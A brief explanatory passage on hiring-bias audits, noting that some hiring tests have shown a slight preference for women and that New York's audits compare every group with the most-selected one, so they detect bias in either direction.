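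Many hiring tests have found a slight preference for women, so checks need to detect bias toward either sex. New York's audits would reveal either preference equally well, because they compare every group with the one selected most often.
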